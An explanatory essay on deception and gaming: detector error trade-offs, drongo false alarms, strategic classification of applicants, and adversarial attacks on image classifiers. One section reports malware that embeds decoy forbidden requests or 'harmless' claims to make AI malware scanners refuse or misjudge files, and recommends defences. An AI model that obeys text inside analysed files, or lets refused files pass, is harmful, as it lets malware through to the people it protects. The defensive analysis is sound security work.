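If the detector instead caught 90% of lies and wrongly flagged 20% of true claims, the share would be 82%. A conservative detector lets enough lies pass to make lying worthwhile, while an aggressive one often flags true claims, so a sender who wants to be misjudged can gain by telling the truth and being disbelieved.

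More honesty doesn't necessarily help the receiver. In numerical examples, swapping the two error rates left the receiver equally well off, since a claim that is usually false can be as informative as one that is usually true. For a fixed difference between β and α, the receiver did best when the two error rates were equal, but Pawlick and colleagues did not prove that this always holds.

In another numerical example, the deceiver, who owned the machines, benefited when the intruder had a better detector. Honeypots made up 10% of the machines, and an intruder with a poor detector attacked every machine. With a better detector, the intruder began to act on its alarms and sometimes withdrew from real machines.

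These results don't transfer directly to fireflies, because a female looking for a mate wants the male to recognise her. They also don't fit birds that give false alarms to steal food, because the bird gains when its victims flee, whether or not a predator is present.

### Drongos and the value of variety

The fork-tailed drongo, whose varied eggs seem to defeat most African cuckoos, also deceives other animals to steal their food. It warns of real predators, but it also gives alarm calls when there is no danger and takes the food that fleeing animals leave behind. Pied babblers are among its regular victims. According to *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (2023), babblers defend themselves better by responding to drongo alarms, but have to tolerate the false ones.

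Babblers should tolerate many false alarms. If ignoring a real hawk harms a babbler 100 times as much as dropping a meal, the odds are the same as in Nesse's lion example, and the babbler should keep fleeing until about 99% of alarms are false. The male firefly can tolerate far less deception because responding itself puts him in danger.

Drongos' victims respond less when they hear the same false alarm repeatedly. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) found, in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, that drongos avoid this by imitating the alarm calls of the species they rob and changing the type of call between attempts on the same species. Science News reports that babblers in the experiments reacted less to the third repetition of a call, but fled as fast as ever if the third alarm was of a different kind. Imitations of the babblers' own alarm, or of another bird's, also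 distracted them for longer than a drongo's own alarm did.

Wild drongos behave as these results suggest they would. In 688 attempted thefts in the Kalahari, a drongo was more likely to change its call after a failure than after a success. After a change, the next attempt was more than four times as likely to succeed. That figure alone doesn't show that the change caused the success, because drongos may have switched calls when conditions were already more favourable. The experiments with babblers make the causal explanation more convincing.

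A drongo doesn't need to understand what its victims believe. It could simply repeat a call that worked and change one that failed. Flower told National Geographic that the birds might show how apparently complex behaviour can arise from simple mechanisms. If babblers judge each kind of call by its own record, a drongo can spread its false alarms across several calls so that no single call is false too often. However, Flower and colleagues acknowledged that victims might eventually get used to the whole repertoire, according to Vassar College's *The Need to Deceive*.

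A receiver can also judge an alarm by who gives it. Siberian jays live in groups, and intruding neighbours sometimes give false warnings to get at food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded warnings to breeding jays in the wild. The breeders fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. A neighbour would therefore gain less from varying its call if the breeders still recognised its voice. This defence would probably help babblers less, because drongos also give true warnings and can imitate other species.

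Some animals may have no special defence against deceptive alarms. For *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) filmed a wild band in China that people fed. They found evidence of deceptive alarms, most often from adult females, but no direct evidence of counter-deception. The monkeys responded to alarms more often when competition for food was high.

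### Malware that tries to make an AI refuse

Security teams increasingly use language models to help examine suspicious files. The model reads text extracted from a program and reports what the program appears to do. Many models refuse requests on certain dangerous subjects, and malware authors can exploit these refusals.

In September 2026, the security company ESET described a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a decoy request of the kind that language models refuse, which had no effect on what the script did when it ran. ESET concluded that the group wanted the request to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the harmful code.

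The decoy text is a fake request for help, so the language model's refusal is a false alarm about the text. If the scanner then treats the file as safe, it misses the malware because of that false alarm.

ESET described an attempt but named no product that had failed. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) covers an earlier case, which led to a similarly limited warning that decoy text can disrupt a weak system that gives the start of a file to a language model without clearly separating it from trusted instructions. Conventional detection rules and checks on the program's behaviour still work.

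Some experimental evidence suggests that text inside malware can influence an AI analyst. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports tests by the security group Cisco Talos in which the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This figure does not cover refusals alone, because the techniques that Talos tracks include text claiming that a file is harmless. A commercial product may have other checks, so it could still catch malware that succeeded in these tests.

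Talos identified 84 samples of such malware, from four families, dating from January 2025 to July 2026. These are few compared with all malware, but the technique is easy to copy. Text from the first family later appeared word for word in nine other scripts, which Talos attributed to at least four actors.

Copying also makes the decoys easier to find. The language model has to be able to read the text, so a scanner can search for it too. Legitimate programs rarely try to influence an AI analyst, so such text is evidence of malware. Attackers can change the wording, much as drongos change their calls, but if the scanner looks for any attempt to influence it, they can't remove the evidence unless they stop using decoy text.

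### What to do with a refusal

The decoy works if a scanner lets a file through whenever the language model refuses to analyse it. Blocking every refused file stops malware from getting in this way, but also blocks legitimate files on sensitive subjects. An attacker able to insert decoy text into someone else's software could also get that software blocked.

ESET recommends running further checks when output is missing, and says no language model should have sole authority to declare code safe. Fetterman recommends designing the system to treat text inside a sample only as evidence, never as an instruction. These measures are useful because, as ESET points out, current language models can't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted content.

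Further checks can be slow if they require people. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026) reports that a trained analyst can take hours to weeks to confirm that a file is malicious. ESET warns that attackers could exploit this delay by steering AI systems towards actions that need human review. A decoy would then be useful to attackers even if it never got a file approved.

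Suppose a team can review 20 refused files a day and normally receives 10. If an attacker adds 100 decoys a day, the backlog grows by 90 files a day. After ten days it reaches 900, and a new file waits 45 days if the team reviews them in order. If the team instead reviews a random 20 of each day's 110 files and discards the rest, each malicious file has only about an 18% chance of being reviewed. The team might also start taking refusals less seriously, as babblers do with a repeated alarm.

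A refused file should therefore go first to automatic checks that don't depend on a language model, such as running the program in an isolated environment and watching what it does. If these settle 95% of cases, only five or six of the 110 daily files reach a person, and an attacker would need 20 times as many decoys to fill the reviewers' day. Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice-president for artificial intelligence, told Help Net Security (2026) that some of these checks may be cheaper and more reliable than using complex AI models for every problem. He also mentioned reputation systems, which judge a file partly by its origin, as Siberian jays judge a warning call.

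The owner still has to decide whether to release a file early, which gives malware time to act, or hold it, which delays legitimate users. A company can probably hold an unexpected attachment from a stranger for several days, but a hospital may not be able to wait that long for an urgent software update.

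## Applicants who game a published rule: the role of cost

Many university applicants who try to influence an admissions decision deserve a place, and a rule that is hard to game may also be hard for them to satisfy. Malware defences don't raise the same concern, because malware authors have no legitimate claim to succeed.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books do better at school. If a university used this in admissions, parents could buy books and leave them unread. Such gaming breaks no rule but brings an advantage that the rule's designer didn't intend. As with a mail filter, keeping the rule secret doesn't reliably prevent gaming, and regulators sometimes require disclosure.

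Strategic classification treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the university first publishes a rule and applicants who know it may then change their features at a cost. In the version by Hardt and colleagues, an applicant receives a payoff of 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so an applicant changes only if reaching some accepted profile costs less than 2. The university wants to accept only the applicants who were qualified before they changed anything. Accepting someone unqualified is a miss, and rejecting someone qualified is a false alarm.

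### A bar that has to rise

Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, those with 60 or more are qualified, and each 10 points of faking costs 1. If the bar is at 60, an applicant at 50 pays 1 for something worth 2, and everyone from 40 upwards gets in. (An applicant exactly 20 points short breaks even. Hardt and colleagues assume that such people stay put, but the numbers are simpler if they go ahead.)

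If the university raises the bar to 80, an applicant at 59 would have to pay 2.1 to reach it. Acceptance is worth only 2, so that applicant gives up. Everyone at 60 or above still gets in, so the university makes no mistakes. But a qualified applicant at 60 must now pay 2, the full value of acceptance. At this bar, the only applicants who fake their scores are qualified people who would otherwise be wrongly rejected.

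The less it costs to fake points, the further the bar must rise. If faking 10 points costs 2, a bar of 70 is enough to keep out every unqualified applicant. If it costs 0.5, the bar has to be 100, and if it costs any less, no bar on this scale will work.

Real applications have many features, but sometimes the problem can be reduced to one number. Suppose every profile has a price, and moving to a more expensive one costs the difference, as with books. Applicants who game the rule then choose the cheapest accepted profile, and they get in if their own profile's price is nearly as high. Any rule therefore admits everyone above a certain price, so the university only has to choose that price. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable, and prove that an efficient algorithm can then learn a rule close to the best possible from past examples.

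### The burden on honest applicants

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what such rules do to the people they are supposed to accept. Their "social burden" is the average cost that a qualified person would have to pay to be accepted, whether or not they would choose to pay it. In the example above, it works out as follows:

| Bar | Unqualified and accepted (share of all applicants) | Qualified and rejected (share of all applicants) | Social burden |
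|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| 70 | 10% | 0% | 0.125 |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0% | 10% | 1.125 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever it costs something to look more likely to be qualified and nothing to look less so. Under that condition, any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary rule, which ignores gaming, also imposes a higher burden. They argue that institutions should often choose a rule between the ordinary one and the most accurate one. In the example, a bar of 70 removes half the mistakes and imposes a quarter of the burden that a bar of 80 would.

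The burden also depends on how much it costs each applicant to raise a score. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) points out that most earlier models assumed equal costs for everyone. Suppose faking costs a second group of applicants 2 per 10 points, perhaps because they can't afford coaching. At a bar of 80, qualified members of this group with scores below 70 give up, so the university rejects a quarter of the group's qualified applicants and none of the first group's.

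At a bar of 70, every qualified applicant in both groups gets in, but the burden is 0.125 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. As *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out, equal acceptance rates among qualified people do not guarantee similar burdens. Raising the bar to 80 widens the gap between the groups' burdens from 0.125 to 0.5. Milli and colleagues prove that greater accuracy widens such gaps under two definitions of disadvantage.

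### When a signal separates the qualified from the rest

The bar of 80 works because reaching it costs qualified applicants at most 2 and everyone else more than 2. The economist Michael Spence made a similar argument about education in 1973. Suppose able workers produce 2 and others produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Schooling teaches nothing useful for the job, and each unit costs an able worker 0.5 and any other worker 1. Employers pay 2 to workers with at least y units of schooling and 1 to the rest.

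Completing the required y units of schooling then raises a worker's pay by 1. Schooling costs less able workers y, so they skip it if y is more than 1. It costs able workers only 0.5 × y, so they study as long as y is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the groups. A requirement near 2 separates them no better than one just above 1, but costs able workers almost twice as much. If schooling cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them.

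The corresponding idea in biology is the handicap principle, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. On this view, a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because only a strong male can carry such a burden. In 1990, Alan Grafen showed with a mathematical model that such signals can be stable if a tail of a given size harms a weak male more than a strong one.

Critics, including Szabolcs Számadó and Dustin Penn, object that waste does not keep signals honest. A tail that burdened all males equally would not help females choose between them if all males also gained equally from having it. Signallers can also differ in how much they benefit, rather than in their costs. A hungry chick gains more from food than a well-fed one, so begging can be worthwhile only for the hungry chick even if it takes the same effort from both. And honest signallers may bear almost no cost, provided that liars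 would bear a large one. For example, a dark patch of feathers might take little energy to grow but still be a reliable sign of strength if rivals attack weak birds that have one.

This last objection suggests a less burdensome defence for the university when applicants lie outright. If it checks transcripts and catches one forgery in ten, forging gains an applicant 2 nine times in ten, so a penalty worth more than 18 deters it. If the checks catch half of all forgeries, the penalty only has to exceed 2. Honest applicants lose nothing unless the university wrongly accuses them. But penalties for lying don't stop parents from buying books that go unread, because those parents have not lied about anything.

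### Gaming and improvement

An applicant who buys books changes only the feature the university measures, whereas one who studies also changes the ability the university cares about. Hardt and colleagues judge every decision by what the applicant was like at the start. By that standard, accepting someone who went from 50 to 60 by studying counts as a mistake.

Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, let applicants either game the test or study for it. If gaming takes less effort and there is only one decision, everyone who responds will game. But an applicant who faces repeated tests may do better to study, because the ability gained carries over to later tests, while a score has to be faked each time.

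A unit of improvement costs an applicant c⁺, and a unit of gaming costs c⁻. A fraction γ of any ability survives until the next test, and the applicant values a future payoff at β times a present one. A unit of improvement today therefore saves γ units of work at the next test, which is worth βγc⁺ today. This makes the long-run cost of improvement (1 − βγ)c⁺, and Huang and colleagues prove that nobody will improve if it is more than c⁻. Suppose improvement costs 3 and gaming costs 1. If β and γ are both 0.9, the long-run cost of improvement is 0.57, so it can compete with gaming. If β stays at 0.9 but applicants forget half of what they learn between tests, the long-run cost is 1.65 and nobody improves.

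Even when improving is easy enough, the threshold has to be set at the right level. Huang and colleagues assume that reaching a higher level itself raises ability, for example because good students get more attention from teachers. If the threshold is low compared with this boost, people study too little and fake the rest. At intermediate thresholds, people near the threshold study, those further away cheat, and those furthest away do nothing. If the threshold is too high, nobody studies.

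A series of increasingly difficult tests can keep the next threshold within reach. Huang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a well-chosen series can bring people to any level through honest effort alone. The proof assumes that people know the thresholds and plan perfectly over an unlimited future, which are strong assumptions to make about students.

A stricter rule burdens applicants, but it can also encourage them to improve. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a firm that anticipates gaming sets a higher threshold, which leads both qualified and unqualified people to improve. The supporting experiments used artificial applicants based on real credit score statistics.

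### Doubtful cases, random rules and changing costs

Instead of raising its admission threshold, a university could abstain on doubtful cases and send them for closer inspection. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, prove that this option never makes the decision-maker worse off if it is used optimally, because the decision-maker can always choose never to abstain.

In the paper's main example, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and people above 0 are qualified. Suppose nobody finds it worthwhile to fake more than 1 point, and the university's loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0.3 for an undecided case. If the university decides every case with a cutoff of 0, everyone between −1 and 0 fakes their way in, and the average loss is 0.25 per applicant. If it instead declines to decide on scores between −1 and 1, applicants need a score of 1 to be accepted. Qualified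 people can reach that by faking at most 1 point, but unqualified people would have to fake more. Only applicants with true scores between −1 and 0 are left undecided, and the average loss falls to 0.075.

But just moving the bar to 1 would bring the loss to zero. Alkarmi and colleagues keep the classifier fixed, so their result is most useful to someone who can't change it. The qualified people between 0 and 1 have to fake their scores under either policy. The model also assumes an applicant whose case is left undecided gains nothing. If inspectors later accepted some of these people, faking a doubtful score might be worthwhile.

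Abstaining can also backfire when faking is easy. If applicants are willing to fake up to 3 points, every unqualified applicant fakes when there is no abstention. With abstention, only half of them fake, but they have to fake so much more that the total amount of faking by unqualified applicants rises by a quarter.

A university could also choose its rule at random. In the intrusion game, this worked only if the defender kept each draw secret. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, study repeated decisions in which the university does better if it draws a rule and announces it before the applicant responds. One difference is that a rejected applicant in their model suffers no penalty for faking, so uncertainty deters faking less.

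Randomising here helps the university learn. In one algorithm, which applies when some candidate rule is perfect, the university occasionally announces that it will accept everyone. The next applicant has no reason to fake, so the university sees that person's true features and can discard candidate rules that would have made a mistake. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 applicants, it makes this announcement about 2.6% of the time.

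When no candidate rule is perfect, Hutton and colleagues count how many more mistakes a method makes than the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. For a million applicants and 1,000 candidate rules, their method lowers the bound on these extra mistakes from about 67,000 to 2,600, ignoring constant factors. But when some rule is perfect, randomising helps little once there are enough applicants, because no algorithm can then do better than a limit already known for methods without randomness.

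These results assume that the university knows which profiles each applicant could adopt, and that it learns after every decision whether the applicant was qualified. The second assumption is often unrealistic. For example, a bank never finds out whether someone it turned away would have repaid a loan.

A rule can change the cost of gaming it. When American colleges made standardised tests optional, demand for test preparation fell and families spent more on essay coaching. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a university that knows this year's costs but only a range for next year's, which shifts depending on the rule it chooses this year. The university chooses the rule that minimises this year's loss plus the worst loss it might face next year.

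They compared this method with one that ignores the effect on future costs, using artificial applicants based on real distributions of test scores and extracurricular activities. These are the results per 100 applicants:

| | Method that anticipates changing costs | Method that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, first year | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Wrong decisions, second year | 7.4 | 23.7 |
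| Qualified applicants who gamed, first year | 23.5 | 9.1 |
| Unqualified applicants who gamed, first year | 13.4 | 24.6 |

The method that anticipates changing costs makes far fewer mistakes over the two years, mainly because its first rule raises the cost of gaming in the second year. But in the first year, more than twice as many qualified applicants have to game the rule. The size of the benefit depends on how strongly the first year's rule affects the second year's costs, and Alhanouti and colleagues chose the strength of that effect themselves.

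### Why the best rule can be hard to find

When applicants are judged on a single score, the best cutoff is easy to find. But when people can move between many profiles at arbitrary costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. One fallback is to start with some rule and change the decision on one profile at a time until no single change helps. This produces a local optimum, which may be worse than the best rule.

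Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that even a local optimum can be hard to find. The problem is PLS-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of local search problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

Their proof uses qualified people whose profile is easy for a larger unqualified group to copy. The university does better to reject that profile, so it can admit the qualified people only by accepting another profile that they can reach but the copiers can't. Each such profile also belongs to some unqualified people, and several qualified groups may be able to reach it, so whether it is worth accepting depends on which other profiles the university accepts. This is a worst case, and Anagnostides and colleagues do not claim that real admissions data look like it.

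Gaming can also make a rule harder to learn from examples. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) construct a set of rules on a single score that is easy to learn if nobody games. Once each person can change their score by a fixed amount, no amount of data guarantees a nearly optimal rule. The rules in this set accept isolated points scattered along the scale, and no real university would use such a rule. They also prove that learning remains possible if both the rules and the possible changes can be described using ordinary arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. This covers most rules in practical use.

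### Tests on real applicants

Researchers have tested very little of this theory on real applicants. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. But they had to assume what each change would cost a spammer. In the admissions and credit experiments described above, researchers also calculated people's responses instead of observing them.

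Milli and colleagues consider it unlikely that real people play the best response exactly, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that they depart from it substantially. If some applicants at 59 would pay 2.1 for a place worth 2, or some at 60 don't realise they need to fake anything, a bar of 80 will produce mistakes of both kinds.

The best field evidence concerns signals that take effort to produce, such as the written proposals workers use to apply for jobs on the website Freelancer.com. Before language models, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the site to estimate a mathematical model in which this effort helped employers recognise able workers. They then simulated the extreme case in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the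 top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a large online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Access to the tool made letters more closely tailored to the job. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52%, immediately and most sharply among experienced employers. Employers relied more on workers' previous jobs, which a writing tool can't supply. This fits Spence's argument, since a signal that becomes easy for everyone to produce no longer separates able workers from the rest. However, callbacks show only how employers reacted, not whether they hired worse workers.

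## Image classifiers and small changes to pixels

Changing the pixels of a digital photograph takes almost no effort, unlike gaming a test, where every extra point takes work. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers therefore limit the size of the change instead of penalizing the attacker for it. The attacker may make any change within the limit, which is usually small enough that a person would not notice the difference.

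A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Here they are scaled from 0 to 1. One common limit on changes to an image, called ε, applies to each number separately and is often set at 8/255, or about 0.031. Another applies to the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers.

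### How small changes add up

The simplest image classifier multiplies each number x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above zero. Moving x_i by ε in the right direction lowers the score by ε · |w_i|. Moving all n numbers lowers it by

ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|)

For example, a classifier with weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 gives an image with pixel values 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 a score of 0.30 − 0.15 + 0.08 − 0.20 = 0.03, just above zero. If ε is 0.05, the attacker lowers the first and third pixel values by 0.05 and raises the other two by the same amount. The sizes of the weights add up to 1.4, so the score falls by 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.07 to −0.04, and the classifier's answer changes.

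With thousands of numbers, much smaller changes are enough. Suppose that in photographs of cats, each of the 3,072 numbers averages 0.01 above or below 0.5, depending on its position, and that in photographs of dogs the differences are reversed. Individual photographs vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single number is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. But a classifier that adds up all the numbers, weighting each by +1 where cats average above 0.5 and by −1 where they average below it, gives cats an average score of 30.7 and dogs −30.7, with a standard deviation of 11.1, so it is right 99.7% of the time.

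An attacker who can change each number by 8/255 can shift the score by 96.4, which makes nearly every answer wrong. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only 1.7. An opponent is harder to deal with than noise in any detector, but the ratio between the two shifts grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is especially large for images.

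### Following the gradient

A neural network's score is not a simple weighted sum, but for small enough changes it behaves almost like one. The gradient then takes the place of the weights. It lists how quickly the network's loss rises or falls as each number in the image changes, where the loss, L, is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. In the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, the attacker moves every number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

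x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct class, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero).

The gradient describes the network only near the starting image, so one large step may go the wrong way. The iterated form takes many small steps of size η and recalculates the gradient after each:

δ ← clip(δ + η · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

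The change so far is δ, and "clip" moves any entry past the limit back to it. Researchers call this attack projected gradient descent, or PGD. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) used 100 steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255. An ordinary network classified 88% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none of the altered ones.

An attacker needs access to the network to calculate the gradient. Without that access, the attacker can train a substitute network and attack it instead, as with a mail filter. This can work because changes that fool one network often fool another.

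### Training on attacked images

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write its aim as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The network's parameters are θ, and E is the average over images and their correct classes. The inner maximum is the attacker's best reply to the current network, and the outer minimum is the designer's choice given that reply, so this is a Stackelberg game with the designer moving first. In practice, training repeats the following steps:

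1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each one, using the network as it now stands.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered images, with their original labels.
4. Adjust θ to reduce that loss.

With ten attack steps, each adjustment requires eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images. In the cats and dogs example, suppose one strong feature also averages 0.8 in cats and 0.2 in dogs, with the same variation as before. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 93% of the time, and 91% when an attacker shifts the feature by 8/255. A classifier that uses the 3,072 faint differences is right 99.7% of the time without an attacker but almost never with one. Training on attacked images makes the network rely more on the strong feature, so it loses any accuracy the faint differences had provided.

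Zhang and colleagues compared 229 networks trained in different ways and found that adversarial training usually improved resistance to random changes as well as to changes chosen by an attacker. Methods designed for random changes kept more accuracy on unaltered images but gave less protection against an attacker.

Training this way does not guarantee robustness, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum. A network may resist every change PGD finds and still fail on others.

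### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing does provide a guarantee. The designer takes any classifier, runs it on many copies of an image with different random noise added to each, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each number. If a share p of all possible noisy copies get the top answer, and p is more than half, no change shorter than

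R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.32.

The proof, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, uses the same reasoning as the Neyman–Pearson detector. An attacker who adds a change of length r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. Of all classifiers that give the top answer to a share p of the original cloud, the one whose share drops most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ gives the share of the standard normal curve below a point. This stays above one half as long as r is less than R, and every other classifier that starts with share p keeps at least as much.

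The designer can't test every noisy copy, so they estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62 for σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies in agreement, the radius rises only to 0.95. More noise also increases the radius, but only if the classifier can still recognise the image.

The guarantee covers changes up to a certain total length, so it is weaker against an attacker who can change every number slightly. A length of 0.32 spread evenly over 3,072 numbers allows each to change by only about 1.5/255. Covering a change of 8/255 to every number would require a length of 1.74. Smoothing was still an advance for large images. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) reports that nobody had shown a certified defence to be feasible on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs,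 before the first work on smoothing.

### What the limits leave out

Neither defence covers changes beyond its stated limit. A certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's answer will stay the same, not that the answer is correct.

A sticker can fool a classifier that resists faint changes across the whole image. A patch 5 pixels square covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but the attacker can choose its 75 numbers freely. Each number can change by as much as 1, and the total length of the change can reach 8.7, far beyond both limits. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a network that resists small changes across the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels, and that available benchmarks don't test for this.

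A classifier can also be too stable. Erasing the bar of a handwritten 7 can turn it into a 1. If the bar covers six dark pixels in a black-and-white image, erasing it makes a change of length √6, or about 2.4. A classifier with a certified radius of 2.5 around the original would still have to label the altered image a 7. Someone altering an amount on a cheque could exploit this, and a larger certified radius would make the problem worse. The radius has to be small enough that no change within it alters what the image shows, so for some images it must be very small.

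### Why so many defences failed

Many defences seemed to work because researchers tested them with unsuitable attacks. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the network. Small enough changes then usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the attacker can calculate the gradient without the rounding step and use it to attack the full system. If the attack raises a value from 0.52 to 0.551, the defence rounds it to 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the network receives a change about three times as large as the one the attacker made.

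This is called gradient masking. Randomised defences can cause it too, because the gradient differs from one draw to the next. The attacker's standard remedy is to average the gradient over many draws. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, Athalye and colleagues used such methods in 2018 to defeat most of the defences proposed at the time. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences. Most of the designers had already tested their defences against adaptive attacks, but had not fitted those attacks closely enough to the defence.

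A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, so researchers began to standardise the minimum test. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. One of the four does not need the gradient, so gradient masking is less likely to stop it. The paper *RobustBench* reports that, in a large study, AutoAttack almost always found lower robust accuracy than the defences' designers had claimed. Designers may learn to beat AutoAttack in particular, so the leaderboard also accepts results from attacks tailored to one defence. Newer defences, including some copied from immune cells, have to pass the same tests.

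Scionis and colleagues object that the leaderboard tests each defence at only one limit. A network may do best at 8/255 but fall behind another at 12/255. When they varied the limit on total length on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. They propose searching for the smallest change that fools the network on each image, which gives its robust accuracy at every limit.

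They also tested combinations of attacks on 13 defences that they had not used to choose the combinations. When the limit was on the total length of the change to the image, a combination using 4,000 passes through the network was at least as effective on 12 of the 13 as AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566. The leaderboard's figures are therefore upper estimates of robust accuracy, while certificates give lower estimates.

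### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 defended networks on RobustBench. The most robust network for CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary images, and 75.28% when AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The average accuracy under attack for all 98 networks in that category was 53.4%. The newest of these networks date from 2024, so the 75.28% record may reflect less recent effort as well as the difficulty of the problem.

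Papers on defences usually report ordinary and robust accuracy, but leave out how well an undefended network would have done. Bunzel compared the ten most robust networks in each category with the median undefended one, leaving out undefended networks that had trained on extra data:

| Images and limit on the change | Average robust accuracy, all defended networks | Ordinary accuracy, ten most robust | Ordinary accuracy, median undefended | Difference in points |
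|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per number | 53.4% | 93.7% | 98.7% | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 76.4% | 93.8% | 98.7% | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per number | 32.1% | 74.9% | 90.0% | 15.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per number | 46.7% | 77.9% | 82.5% | 4.6 |

Networks trained on CIFAR-100 lose the most accuracy, possibly because the dataset has a hundred classes instead of ten, and similar classes are harder to tell apart without faint clues.

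Some of the difference comes from network design, because the undefended networks often have different designs from the defended ones. When Bunzel compared all the defended networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points. About half of these matches were approximate, and with only the exact matches the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, calculate overall accuracy as

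(1 − ρ) · ordinary accuracy + ρ · robust accuracy

where ρ is the share of images that an attacker has altered. For an early adversarially trained network, whose ordinary accuracy was 87.3% instead of 95.2%, the defence paid off only if attackers altered more than about 17% of images.

The same calculation with newer figures gives a lower break-even point. Bunzel's best undefended network for CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5% accuracy. If we assume that it fails on every attacked image, the most robust network does better once ρ exceeds 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.3), or about 7%. If a mistake on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as any other mistake, the break-even point falls to 0.8%. A system that checks identity documents might therefore need the defence, though a phone that sorts holiday photographs probably doesn't.

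### Is there an equilibrium?

Pinot and colleagues asked whether the contest between classifier and attacker has a pure equilibrium, in which neither side randomises. One can exist for a trivial reason if the attacker faces no penalty for altering images. In the earlier example, harmless scores form a bell curve around 0, harmful scores form one around 2, and the threshold is 1. An attacker who can shift any score by 0.5 moves all of them towards the threshold, including those too far away to cross it. The curves now centre on 0.5 and 1.5 but still cross at 1, so the designer has no reason to move the threshold, even though the error rate has risen from 16% to 31%.

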